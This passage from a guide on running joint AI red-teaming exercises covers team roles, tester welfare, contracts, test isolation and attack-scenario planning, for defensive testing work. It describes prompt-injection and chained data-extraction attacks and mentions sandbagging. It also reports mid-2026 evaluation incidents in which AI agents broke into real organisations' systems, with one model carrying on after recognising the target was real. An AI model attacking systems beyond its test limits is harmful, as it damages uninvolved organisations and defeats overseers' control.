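A well-chosen team can still have too little standing to do its job. The people Ren and colleagues interviewed were 26 on average, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern needs some courage to tell a senior engineer that the product isn't ready, and more if the boss has already hinted that the engineers should win.

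The testers also knew little about the people they were meant to protect. When the researchers asked who those people were, the testers gave vague answers, such as teenagers or people who are easily misled. Red teaming usually began after the developers had finished building, and sometimes just before release, when it was too late to learn much from users. Some testers worked from lists of forbidden words. One specialist received a list of four or five thousand terms and tried to get a government chatbot to use them. This method may satisfy a regulator, but it can't uncover harms that don't involve a forbidden word.

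Risks to vulnerable users can go unnoticed until after release. One tester described a survey which found that elderly people who receive false information from an AI weather or disaster alert are unlikely to trust the technology again. A tester who sees the same false alert will probably record one wrong answer and miss the loss of trust, which the team can only discover by asking users.

Field experts can't fully replace users either. A company building an AI therapist invited psychologists to help. Their questionnaires were fine in themselves, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when they received them from a chatbot. People in distress also had little patience for long questionnaires, so the company had to shorten them.

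We can't tell from the interviews how common any of this is, because the researchers recruited 17 people in one country, partly through the participants' own contacts, and nearly all were men. But junior staff, late testing and pressure from above are hardly unique to China. Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming earlier and combining it with research on users, including malicious ones. One of the companies already does some of this by recruiting particularly aggressive users and placing them among its professional testers.

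### Protecting testers from disturbing material

Red teamers have to read, and sometimes watch, whatever they get the system to produce. Ren and colleagues found that most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. One tester said that the company might give some guidance in meetings, but that testers had to look after their own mental health. At another company, men who tested for AI-generated pornography complained about its effects on them and moved to other work or left. Managers saw women as less likely to quit, and over time gave them all of this work instead of doing anything to reduce the harm.

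Kim and colleagues found that participants' distress and negative feelings both rose after 45 minutes of red teaming. The effects were large, at about 1 on Cohen's d, which compares the average change with how much the changes vary between people. The participants also thought less of their own group afterwards, though their individual self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. One of the five described a pounding heart, and others felt shame or felt that their future might not turn out well.

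The people who are best at recognising a prejudice may be the ones it hurts most, which makes it hard for a planner to decide whether to include them. Keeping them out for their own good isn't obviously kinder, because many of the participants valued the chance to protect others like them, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time.

The researchers used the advertisement to warn applicants about the material, and screened out seven people at higher risk with a questionnaire about trauma. Participants could stop at any time on full pay, and one finished ten minutes early. Researchers with training in counselling watched for signs of distress. After the task, participants did a short breathing exercise, took a break and talked about the experience. Free counselling was available for a week. Nobody reported lasting distress. But the study didn't compare people with and without these precautions, and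 the researchers took their measurements before the break, so it can't show which precautions helped.

In 2024, Ahmad and colleagues recommended informed consent, fair pay and mental health resources, and suggested that automated testing could reduce the time people spend on unpleasant output. But one of the testers in *Organization Matters* pointed out that somebody first has to label the harmful material that developers use to train the tools. Even so, a tool that already exists can spare a team from reading the same abuse hundreds of times. The right to stop without losing pay seems the most valuable of the other precautions, because it costs very little and doesn't depend on a manager noticing that someone is upset.

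### The team in the invented bank case

The invented bank fills the roles as follows.

| Role | Who fills it | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Executive owner | The bank's chief risk officer | Approves the budget and scope, receives the planner's full report, breaks ties between organisations |
| Attack planner | The lead tester at the testing firm | Plans and leads the attacks, keeps the records, writes the first report |
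| Attackers | Two more people from the testing firm, one of whom speaks Polish | Carry out the attacks |
| System managers | The bank's head of mobile banking and the software firm's project lead | Provide a test copy, correct factual errors, plan the repairs |
| Model expert | A safety researcher from the developer | Explains why attacks on the model work and whether retraining is realistic |
| Field experts | A card-fraud investigator and a complaints handler from the bank | Suggest realistic frauds and misunderstandings, judge the answers |
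| Connected systems | The engineer who runs the bank's dispute system | Checks what the assistant actually did there |
| Users | Eight paid customers, including two over 70 and two who write in Polish | Use the assistant normally and say what they understood |
| Risk manager | The bank's head of operational risk | Estimates the cost of each risk scenario |
| Welfare contact | A counsellor from outside the four organisations | Talks to testers in confidence and can pause their work |

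The bank departs from the Japanese guide by having the chief risk officer, not the head of mobile banking, choose and pay the testing firm. It also bars the software firm's and the developer's staff from suggesting attacks until the second week, when everyone contributes. Until then, the outside testers have the diagrams and a working copy, but nobody tells them where the builders think the weak points are, so they are less likely to repeat the builders' assumptions.

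The eight customers ask about fees, upload their own receipts and explain in their own words what they think the assistant told them, without trying to attack it. If three of them believe a charge is refundable when it isn't, the team has found a problem the fraud investigator would probably have missed. The counsellor may not have much to do, because most of the material is about card payments, but some testers will play customers who are abusive or who talk about suicide because of their debts. Anyone can refuse those roles without losing pay.

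The four organisations will sometimes disagree. The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide has an emergency procedure but no rule on who settles disputes between companies, so the invented bank makes its own. The planner decides how to carry out the tests, and any of the organisations can stop a test that might damage a real system. The chief risk officer settles any other disagreement about the exercise, such as whether to drop a risk scenario, within one working day and records the reasons.

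The bank's chief risk officer settles disputes about which tests to run, because the bank would pay for most of the damage and this officer doesn't run the app or have a bonus that depends on the launch date. The officer isn't neutral, since the bank is one of the four organisations, but a vote would be worse because the software firm and the developer could block any test that might embarrass them both. Whoever loses a dispute can add a written objection to the report, which goes to the bank's board. Suppose the software firm wants to drop the test with forged receipts because its document reader is due for replacement in April. The testing firm objects that customers will be using the old reader from 1 March, and the chief risk officer keeps the test.

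## Agreeing on access, confidentiality and legal cover

A tester who sends forged receipts to a bank's AI assistant does much the same thing as a fraudster, but with permission. A joint red team should get that permission in writing from every organisation whose systems it will touch. The same agreement can settle which version of the system the testers attack, who may see what they find, and who pays if a test goes wrong.

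### Which version to attack

Ahmad and colleagues sort the access that OpenAI gives outside testers into four levels, according to how many safeguards are already in place.

At the earliest level, testers get a snapshot of the model without any safeguards, early enough for their findings to influence its training. But snapshots are harder to use and less helpful than the finished model, so test results tend to understate what the finished model can do. If a chemist fails to get a dangerous recipe from a snapshot, the finished model may still provide one. The developer also has to do extra engineering to run a snapshot, because it isn't a standard product.

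Later the developer can offer a model with some safeguards, usually refusal training, but without the filters the product will have. Testers can then test how well the refusals withstand attacks, and the developer can use the results to decide which filters to build. The tests can't show how safe the product will be, since a filter might catch an attack that gets past the refusals.

Shortly before release, testers can attack the model with its filters and other safeguards switched on. This is close to what customers will get, but the staff and software that detect abuse and close accounts may still be missing. For example, an attack that works only after 200 attempts would count as a success in the test, although in real use the developer might have closed the account after 20.

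Only the live product includes everything, but customers are using it by then, so the harm testers find may already have happened to someone.

A deployer preparing a launch should insist on testing the complete version before release. Repeating the successful and nearly successful attacks on the model without the filters is also worthwhile, because it shows which safeguard was effective. If a filter alone is stopping an attack, whoever maintains the filter needs to know that before changing it.

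The deployer often can't get the same access to every part of the system. The Japan AI Safety Institute distinguishes black-box tests, in which testers know nothing about the inside of the system, from white-box tests, in which they have its design and settings. Black-box testing is usually the only option for a commercial model, but the deployer can allow white-box tests of software it wrote itself, so the institute recommends choosing the type of test for each part. It also warns that a supplier may provide few logs and limit the number of requests. A team that plans thousands of automated attacks should ask for a higher limit in advance, or it may reach the limit on the first day.

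### Access beyond the chat window

Testers can't answer some questions by prompting the product, whichever safeguards are on. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, describes what else members give outsiders or have considered giving them. What outsiders need depends on their task. Someone repeating the developer's tests needs a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. Someone attacking the safeguards benefits from a list of known weaknesses, to avoid finding them again, and a clear statement of what the model may and may not produce. Someone reviewing the whole argument for releasing a model needs the evidence behind it and the thresholds the developer used. The Forum also mentions versions with limited safety training.

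OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside testers of GPT-5's biological and hacking abilities had versions with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. That helped them look for sandbagging, where a model does badly on purpose because it has detected that it is being tested. A tester who sees only the final answers can easily mistake sandbagging for a lack of ability.

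For its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat its experiments. OpenAI had retrained the models to be as dangerous as it could make them, which takes equipment few others have. It changed this process in response to the reviewers' comments, and published which recommendations it had followed and why it had rejected the rest. A bank can't retrain its supplier's model, but it could ask for a similar review on a smaller scale. For example, one of its testers could spend a day reading how the developer tested for prompt injection.

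The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving outsiders only the information they need, protecting training data and model weights, and checking that testers can keep secrets before giving them any. These precautions are sensible, but they leave the developer to decide what is necessary, and a tester can't ask for a document without knowing that it exists. A joint team can partly solve this by asking each organisation to list its relevant documents, including the ones it doesn't want to share, with a reason for each refusal.

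### Secrecy, ownership and the right to publish

When a company hires outside testers, the Japan AI Safety Institute recommends a contract that covers confidential information, required security measures and, where necessary, audits of the testing firm. The contract should also forbid subcontracting. Otherwise, a bank might carefully vet one firm and then find that a freelancer it has never heard of has details of its fraud controls. The institute also suggests a clause on liability for problems during the exercise. It is probably fair for the company to pay for damage from tests it approved, and for the testing firm to pay for damage from any other tests.

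Contracts are another problem for a joint team, because the organisations often have them only in pairs. In the invented bank case, the bank has a contract with the software firm, which has one with the developer, but the bank may have none with the developer. The testing firm could then have the bank's full permission and still break the developer's terms of use. A single agreement signed by all four organisations avoids this.

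OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors, whose terms are usually secret. Confidential information includes what the testers learn about OpenAI, the work they produce, and the terms of the contract. Testers may use their work for non-commercial research and teaching, whoever formally owns it, but they need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. Output from a model that is still unreleased on the planned publication date is also confidential. This could keep a finding about an early snapshot secret long after the finished model is released, because the snapshot may never be released. One of the excerpts ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets.

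OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, have published reports after such a review. But the published clause on approval doesn't limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse. Under such a clause, a company could block a report because it is embarrassing, even if in practice it objects only on grounds of confidentiality and accuracy. Testers should ask for a contract that lists the permitted grounds for refusal and sets a deadline after which a report counts as approved if the company hasn't replied.

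By contrast, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default, so that others can judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, repeat it. A bank won't want to publish everything about its fraud controls, but it still makes sense to begin with a short list of what must stay secret and let the testers publish the rest. The later section on judging an exercise discusses how much the public should learn about the method.

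OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the results. Some assessors turn the money down. Making payment unconditional removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient, but assessors may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. An article on Tech Policy Press, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments. That would make testers less dependent on any one company, though the industry would still be paying them. The proposal is of little help to a single deployer launching in a few weeks.

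### What rivals may tell each other

Competition law generally restricts what competing companies may tell each other about matters such as future prices, and what they may agree to do together. OpenAI's published excerpts don't deal with it, since each covers one company and its supplier. A red team that includes competitors needs advice from a lawyer who knows the law in the countries concerned.

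Competition law probably allows two firms that sell rival assistants to discuss how hidden text in a receipt gets past a filter. They create a legal risk if they discuss what each charges per customer or when each plans to launch. They would also need legal advice before agreeing that neither will launch until both have fixed a flaw, even if their motive is safety.

The testing firm can hold the raw results and give each company only the findings about its own product, plus a general description of the attacks that worked on several products. The lawyer can check the agenda of joint meetings beforehand. In the invented bank case, none of the four organisations obviously competes with the others, but the developer might one day sell its own customer assistant, and the testing firm works for other banks. Sharing findings with other firms later needs the same care.

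### Dangerous findings and early knowledge

An information hazard is true information that could help someone do harm, such as a newly found jailbreak. Red teams produce such information on purpose, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend strict control over who sees it. The people who repair a flaw usually need the exact prompt, but an executive deciding whether to launch can decide based on the type of attack, how often it worked and how much damage it could do.

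Even supporters of openness would keep some details confidential. The UK AI Security Institute summarises the Canadian institute's position as transparency about an evaluation's purpose and method, combined with "selective disclosure". Evaluators would withhold details of jailbreaks and sensitive test data on hacking or on chemical, biological and similar weapons. Publishing such data could help attackers. It could also make the test unreliable, because later models may have trained on the questions and do well without being any safer.

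Early access can also benefit testers, even if they leak nothing. A researcher who has a new model six weeks before everyone else can have a paper ready on release day. A tester who also runs a company can build a product around an ability that competitors don't know about, and one who invests could trade on the news. The problem gets worse if a developer keeps inviting the same few people, since each invitation makes them better qualified for the next.

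OpenAI's contract excerpts forbid testers to use confidential information for anything except their work for OpenAI. That rules out the most blatant abuse, but researchers will still remember what the model is good at. Developers can reduce the advantage this gives testers by rotating them and by publishing the model's documentation on the day of release. A joint team can also ask its members to declare competing products and investments before they get access.

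### Tests that would be crimes

For most harms, a tester can try to make the system produce the prohibited content. But trying to generate sexual images of children may itself be a crime, and so may possessing them, even if the tester has good intentions and a contract with the developer.

*How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), from the Technology Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, explains that companies work within these limits by testing lawful content, behaviour and scenarios close enough to the illegal ones to be informative. The Coalition recommends that child safety specialists and lawyers decide together which risks a team can test directly and which need a lawful substitute. For example, a team could check whether an image generator that should never produce nudity does so when the request is plainly about adults.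 If it does, the company has a strong reason to repair the filter, and nobody has had to ask for an illegal image.

A substitute can miss problems because a filter might work well on adults but fail on children, or a model might have learned something from illegal images in its training data that no lawful request would reveal. The Coalition accepts that the law limits what testing can reveal, and asks policymakers to allow clearly defined safety tests.

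In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce such images. A company that wants to rely on this should first check that the power is in force and that the authorisation covers its own staff. An exemption in one country does not protect a colleague who opens the same file in another. Joint teams often work across borders, so without specific legal advice they should assume that no exemption applies.

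Illegal material can turn up even when nobody is looking for it. The Technology Coalition says companies must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, or to the relevant authority elsewhere. It has created a standard template for reporting AI-generated material, including material from red teaming. The template lets companies explain that the image came from a test and that there is no suspect or victim of the usual kind, so that investigators don't waste time looking for them. Testers can be given shorter instructions, which are to stop, not to copy or forward anything, and to call the named lawyer.

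### Legal protection for testers

Other tests can break the law too. In many countries it is a crime to enter a computer system without authorisation, whatever the motive. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the country's main anti-hacking law. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing a tester. It is also about security flaws, so someone who tests a chatbot for prejudice or dangerous advice can't be sure that it applies.

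Independent testers without an invitation have the weakest protection, although they depend least on a company's goodwill. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* covers a workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, criticised a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outsiders can't do much about that if they risk being sued or losing their accounts for testing a model.

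Members of a joint red team are in a better position because they can get permission in advance. The permission should specify the people, systems, dates and kinds of attack it covers, and every signatory should promise not to take legal action or close an account over tests within those limits. The promise should also cover honest mistakes, provided the tester stops and reports them quickly. Otherwise, a tester who accidentally opens a real customer's file has a good reason not to report it.

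No organisation can authorise tests on systems that belong to someone else. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of AI flaws, requires tests involving connected outside tools to comply with the tool providers' terms. Testers of a bank's AI assistant may likewise need consent from the cloud provider that hosts it. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises against flooding a commercial service with requests, because that could slow it down for other customers.

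### Where to run the tests

Testers can attack the live system, a close copy of it (a staging environment), or the version the builders are still working on. Attacks on the live system give the most realistic results but can slow it down or trigger its defences. If the system learns from its users, hostile prompts may also make it worse. The institute recommends finding out beforehand whether the team could restore it. A copy is much safer, though it may behave differently from the original. For a product that acts on people's money, a copy is the obvious choice for nearly all tests, with a few harmless checks on the live system at the end.

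The copy needs invented customers, accounts and payments. Real records would expose customers' private information to several companies, and a tester who stole them would cause a real data breach. The invented data should still be as messy as real data, with misspelt names, joint accounts and half-finished disputes, because such details often cause failures that are easy to miss.

Staff who watch for intrusions have to know about the exercise too. Red teaming can set off many alarms, so the Japan AI Safety Institute suggests agreeing to silence some of them temporarily and informing everyone whose systems the tests might affect. But staff who know that a test is on may ignore a real attack that happens at the same time. If the testers use only accounts and network addresses that the monitoring team has on a list, staff can treat alarms from any other source as real. If the organisers want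 to find out whether the monitoring works, they can tell only the head of the monitoring team.

The institute also wants urgent, serious flaws reported to the people concerned immediately, not held for the final report. Sometimes the flaw is in software from a company outside the team, as with the video program that Microsoft's testers found. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* shows one way to handle this. OpenAI prefers to write to the supplier's security address or use a private reporting channel, avoids public bug trackers by default, and restricts who can read the correspondence. In certain circumstances it may inform suitable third parties without the supplier's consent, which matters if the supplier doesn't respond.

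### The breaches of mid-2026

In mid-2026, AI agents in test environments broke into the systems of several real organisations. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations.

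Irregular, an outside testing firm, had built the environment for exercises in which a model breaks into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies that neither had noticed. Claude therefore didn't need to escape the environment to reach the internet.

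In the most serious case, the made-up company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. In four runs Claude attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the firm normally checks whether an invented name is already in use, but missed this little-known site. An OpenAI model given the same exercise attacked the same site. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Meta models had also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular.

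The breaches were easy to miss. Irregular says they happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. Two of the three victims hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic later found a fourth case in August, dating from January. All four involved the same partner.

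Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. But in all four runs against the company with the matching name, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on with the attack. The false statement about the internet explains the start of the attack much better than its continuation. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two problems with the models: they explained away evidence that the targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

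OpenAI (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had given agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It told them which simulated networks to attack and named several systems as off limits, but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet. It later identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The test began on 25 July. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. Compared with a case that went undiscovered from January to August, this quick detection shows the value of monitoring tests while they run.

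Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow these rules. The environment has no internet access by default, and the tester checks this before every evaluation. The tester also has the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. The tester confirms that each task is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way round it. The prompt states the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment, which may turn out to be false. A monitor watches the model's reasoning and actions, and ends the run if the model goes outside the limits.

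These rules don't apply to a bank that uses an ordinary model with its safeguards on, and nobody will ask the invented bank's assistant to break into a network. But the assistant can take actions, so if someone connected the test copy to the real dispute system by mistake, a forged receipt could start a claim against a real shop. Two companies with extensive security expertise failed to notice an open connection, so a joint team should name the person who checks for one. The team's invented shops also need names that belong to nobody. This is easy for web addresses, because internet standards reserve endings such as ".test" for this purpose.

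### Terms for the invented bank case

The bank, the software firm, the developer and the testing firm all sign one agreement.

| Subject | What the four organisations agree |
|---|---|
| Permission | Named testers may attack the test copy from 11 January to 26 February 2027, including retests. Nobody will sue or close accounts over tests within the agreement, or over honest mistakes that testers report the same day. The bank gets the cloud provider's consent. |
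| Versions | Testers get the complete assistant, and also the model without the software firm's filters. They don't get a model without refusal training, because refund fraud doesn't call for one. |
| Documents | Testers get system diagrams and logs at the start. In the second week they also get the builders' lists of known weaknesses and the developer's prompt injection results. |
| Data | All accounts and shops are invented. The eight paid customers hide card numbers on their own receipts, and the bank deletes the copies after the launch decision. |
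| Isolation | The copy can reach only the model and a duplicate of the dispute system. The bank's dispute-system engineer and the attack planner both check this before the first test and after every change. |
| Monitoring | The bank's monitoring team has a list of test accounts and treats every other alarm as real. |
| Stopping | Testing stops if the assistant reaches a real account, a real shop or any unapproved address. |
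| Urgent flaws | The planner phones the chief risk officer and the company that can fix the flaw within an hour. |
| Secrecy | Only the people repairing a flaw see the working attack. The duty of secrecy lasts two years, or longer for trade secrets. |
| Subcontractors | The testing firm uses none without written consent from the other three. |
| Early knowledge | Testers declare competing interests and use what they learn only for this exercise. |
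| Ownership | The bank owns the findings, the other companies may use them for repairs, and the testing firm keeps its methods. |
| Publication | The testing firm may publish 90 days after launch. The others have 30 days to remove secrets, working attacks and factual errors, but can't remove criticism. |
| Payment | The testing firm receives its fixed fee when it delivers the full report, whatever the report contains. |
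| Liability | The bank pays for damage from approved tests. The testing firm pays for damage from unapproved ones, up to the limit of its insurance. |
| Competition | Nobody discusses prices, other clients or unrelated launch plans. A lawyer checks the agendas of joint meetings. |
| Illegal material | Nobody tries to produce it. A tester who comes across it stops, copies nothing and calls the bank's lawyer, who makes any report the law requires. |

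## Writing scenarios and running the attacks

A joint red team never has time to try everything, so it has to choose which harms to look for and how. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends writing two kinds of scenario. A risk scenario describes a harm that could result from using the system and what is at stake, such as a customer's home address. An attack scenario sets out the steps a tester takes to try to cause that harm. One risk scenario usually leads to several attack scenarios, since there may be several ways to get the same address.

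Both belong to the institute's procedure of 15 steps.

| Step | What happens | What the team has at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Management decides whether to hold the exercise | An approved proposal |
| 2 | The company finds money, people and tools, and hires outsiders if necessary | A budget and contracts |
| 3 | The team studies the system and sets the scope and schedule | A plan |
| 4 | The team prepares the test environment and warns anyone the tests could affect | Accounts and a place to test |
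| 5 | Everyone agrees whom to call if something breaks | An emergency contact list |
| 6 | The team writes risk scenarios | A list of harms in order of priority |
| 7 | The planner writes attack scenarios | Routes to each harm |
| 8 | The testers run the attacks | Results |
| 9 | The testers keep records as they go | Evidence that lets someone repeat each attack |
| 10 | The planner announces the end of the attacks | Closed test accounts and restored defences |
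| 11 | The planner analyses the results | Findings and their likely damage |
| 12 | The planner writes a report and checks its facts with others | The red team's report |
| 13 | The system's manager adds the effect on the business | The final report |
| 14 | The manager plans the repairs and management approves them | An improvement plan |
| 15 | The company checks the repairs and retests if necessary | Evidence that the repairs work |

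The Japan AI Safety Institute tried the procedure on a chatbot that answers employees' questions from internal company documents. A sample final report attached to its *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025), the Japanese edition of the guide, gives the results. They're more useful than the guide's general advice because they show which parts of the plan worked.

### From a map of the system to a list of harms

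Step 6 starts with a map of how information moves through the system. In the trial, the system used an employee's question to search internal documents, sent the question and the search results to the model, and returned the model's answer to the employee. An attack could therefore enter through the question or through one of the documents. The map also showed that harmful commands in answers were a less urgent danger, because only people received the answers and a command would do nothing unless someone copied it into another program.

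The team then lists what it has to protect, which in the trial was company know-how and personal information. It also decides how strict to be about each type of failure. The trial team set a low standard for fairness, because the chatbot was only for staff looking up information, and a high one for security, because the documents included company secrets. Harmful content was harder to define. The employees worked in security, so the chatbot had to explain hacking methods when the job required it, but not weapons or pornography. A bank's assistant has no reason to explain hacking. Testers need to settle such questions beforehand to avoid arguing about them after every successful attack.

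The planner, the technical staff and the business side then need to write the risk scenarios together. Under the Japan AI Safety Institute's annex to the guide, they also describe the possible attackers and victims. The trial team's possible attackers included unhappy employees about to leave and managers curious about other departments. Its possible victims included new employees who relied on the documents to learn their jobs. These descriptions give the tester a specific person to play and can reveal harms that a diagram doesn't show.

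The trial team wrote seven risk scenarios:

- Someone gets the chatbot to ignore its instructions and leak secrets.
- Someone plants false information in the documents.
- Someone overloads the system until it stops.
- The chatbot gives harmful answers.
- An employee uses the chatbot to read documents that he or she isn't allowed to open.
- An administrator uploads a confidential document by mistake.
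- Garbled input makes the answers unreliable.

To choose between scenarios, the team scored each from one to three on how feasible the attack was and how much damage it would do. An attack scored three for feasibility if anyone could carry it out with common tools, and one if it needed advanced expertise or special access. It scored three for damage if it would directly leak confidential information, and one if it would cause a minor fault. Totals of five or six counted as high, three or four as medium, and two as low. The team kept the scenarios rated medium or higher.

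The institute offers this scoring only as an example. One weakness is that a difficult attack that would shut down the whole system gets four points, the same as an easy attack that causes a slight delay. A team short of time could treat them the same, so it makes sense to look separately at every scenario with the maximum score for damage.

The trial team dropped the scenario about forbidden documents after lowering its feasibility score, apparently because the test environment had no access restrictions to get around. That was reasonable for the trial, but at a bank the same scenario would belong near the top of the list. Copying another organisation's list of risks is quick, but the priorities may be wrong for the system being tested.

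### Turning a harm into an attack

In step 7, the planner finds out who made each part of the system, because this usually determines how the team can test it. The planner also chooses where the attack enters and which copy of the system it targets. A single exercise can combine an attack through the public website with one that assumes a dishonest employee.

The guide divides an attack on a system built around a language model into three parts. First, the attacker's instructions must reach the model, either by getting past the input checks or by being placed in a document the model reads. The model must then produce the output the attacker wants. Finally, that output must get past any later checks and do damage. The trial team wrote one attack scenario for each part of each risk scenario, 21 in all.

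Dividing the attack like this especially helps a joint team, because different organisations often maintain different checks. If hidden text reaches the model but the model ignores it, customers would notice nothing, but the software firm's filter still has a gap, and the next version of the model might not ignore the text.

The planner then ranks the attack scenarios by the time and money available and checks each for legal and ethical problems. If the team decides not to run a high-risk scenario, the institute still wants it in the report, because a reader could otherwise assume that the team had run it and found nothing.

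### Running the attacks and keeping records

The institute suggests beginning step 8 with the model alone. The testers give it a large collection of known attacks, including published ones unrelated to the system under test, to learn which types the model is vulnerable to. In the trial this took about 10,000 inputs. Automated tools can run such a collection quickly, but many of the successes they report aren't real, so a person has to check them.

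The testers then write attacks for the particular system, working backwards from the output they want. For example, to get a bank's assistant to fetch the wrong customer's record, a tester first finds out what a request for a record looks like inside the system, then looks for text that makes the model produce such a request. This takes ordinary security skills as well as knowledge of AI.

The testers attack the complete system only after this preparation. They start from the prepared attacks, changing the wording when one nearly works and following up anything unexpected, and they try each input several times.

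Testers keep records mostly because someone will have to repeat the attack after the repair. They shouldn't rely on memory, because a small change in wording can decide whether an attack works. An automated tool can save its own logs. For manual attacks, the institute recommends placing a proxy, a program that relays and copies all traffic, between the tester and the system. After a successful attack, the tester also takes a screenshot and saves any evidence of how far the damage spread.

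### What the chatbot trial found

The trial team prepared 70 attack procedures and ran 61 of them after dropping the scenario about forbidden documents. While running them, it added 12 modified procedures and 27 new ones. Of the 100 procedures run, seven succeeded or possibly succeeded: four prepared, one modified and two new.

The prepared attacks worked about as often (4 of 61) as those the testers improvised during the exercise (3 of 39). But one of the improvised attacks produced the only sign that the chatbot might reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions for how it should behave. The team would have missed this if it had kept strictly to its plan, so a sensible schedule leaves some time for ideas that come up during the tests.

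The seven attacks involved three weaknesses. Users could override the chatbot's instructions, the chatbot didn't filter out confidential documents properly, and it might reveal its system prompt. Several attacks were quite ordinary requests, such as asking for summaries of documents with a confidentiality label. The team rated none of the weaknesses as high risk, partly because employees would check the chatbot's output before any client saw it.

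The trial doesn't show how often such a leak would happen in normal use, because the team had deliberately put a confidential document and a contaminated one where the chatbot could find them. The team also didn't always confirm that an attack would have caused damage. Most strangely, it never checked whether the chatbot's ordinary answers were true, although it had set a high standard for preventing false information. A wrong answer could lead to a security incident at a client. Testing for false answers requires someone to ask normal questions and compare the answers with the documents, as well as think like an attacker.

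### How Microsoft describes an attack

Microsoft's AI Red Team uses a standard description for everything it tests. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the description covers the system, the actor (the person the tester is playing), the technique, the weakness that let the technique work, and the impact. Where possible, the team matches its techniques to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, and MITRE ATLAS, a similar catalogue for AI. The team also records the procedure, which is the exact steps to repeat the attack.

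In one example scenario, a scammer sends an email with hidden instructions to a user whose AI assistant summarises emails, and the assistant adds a malicious link to its summary. The system is the email assistant, the actor is the scammer, and the technique is prompt injection. The weakness is that models have trouble telling instructions from data. The impact depends on the link, which might install malware or steal the user's data.

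Separating the technique from the weakness is useful because the two rarely match one to one. In the Japanese trial, seven attacks came from three weaknesses, so a list of attacks would have made the repair work look more than twice as big. But a single weakness may also need several repairs. In a joint team, the description also helps people from different professions understand each other. For example, a fraud investigator can fill in the actor and the impact without knowing anything about models.

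The description also works when there is no attacker. In an operation before 2025, Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias. The actor was an average user who asked for pictures of people at work, such as a secretary and a boss, without giving their gender. The testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. They needed many pictures to look for a pattern, because a single picture of a male boss proves nothing. Somebody still has to decide what pattern would be acceptable.

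Another of the Microsoft team's lessons from 100 products is to match the attack to the model's abilities. A small model may not understand instructions written in code, so testing it with them wastes time, but a larger model might obey them. Models have improved a great deal since Microsoft wrote this, so teams can now rule out fewer attacks for this reason.

Another lesson is to try simple attacks first. Researchers can calculate inputs that break a model, but their methods usually need full access to the model and a lot of computing power. Real attackers mostly write prompts by hand, and Microsoft's testers found that this often worked at least as well. Deployers can therefore run useful tests on a small budget, though fraudsters can use the same methods.

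Microsoft also recommends combining attacks. In one operation, testers used prompts in a less common language to discover which internal functions a system had. They then used hidden instructions to make the system write a script that ran those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A team that tested only for offensive answers would have missed this attack.

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model that reads untrusted material can produce any output, including any private information it has been given. This assumption is pessimistic but good for planning tests, because testers can ask what the worst possible output would be and then check whether the rest of the system would stop it.

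### People, scripts and AI agents

A human tester can read an answer, notice something odd and adjust the attack. People are therefore best at finding new types of failure, and at attacks that depend on how a particular business works. But manual testing is slow and expensive, and two equally experienced testers may find quite different failures.

Scripts send prepared inputs and save the replies. They're good for covering known attacks and for repeating a test exactly after a fix. Running another attempt takes little effort, but checking the results can take days. If a tool flags 2% of 10,000 attacks as successful, somebody has to read 200 replies. Scripts also can't find attacks that nobody put on the list, such as a refund fraud.

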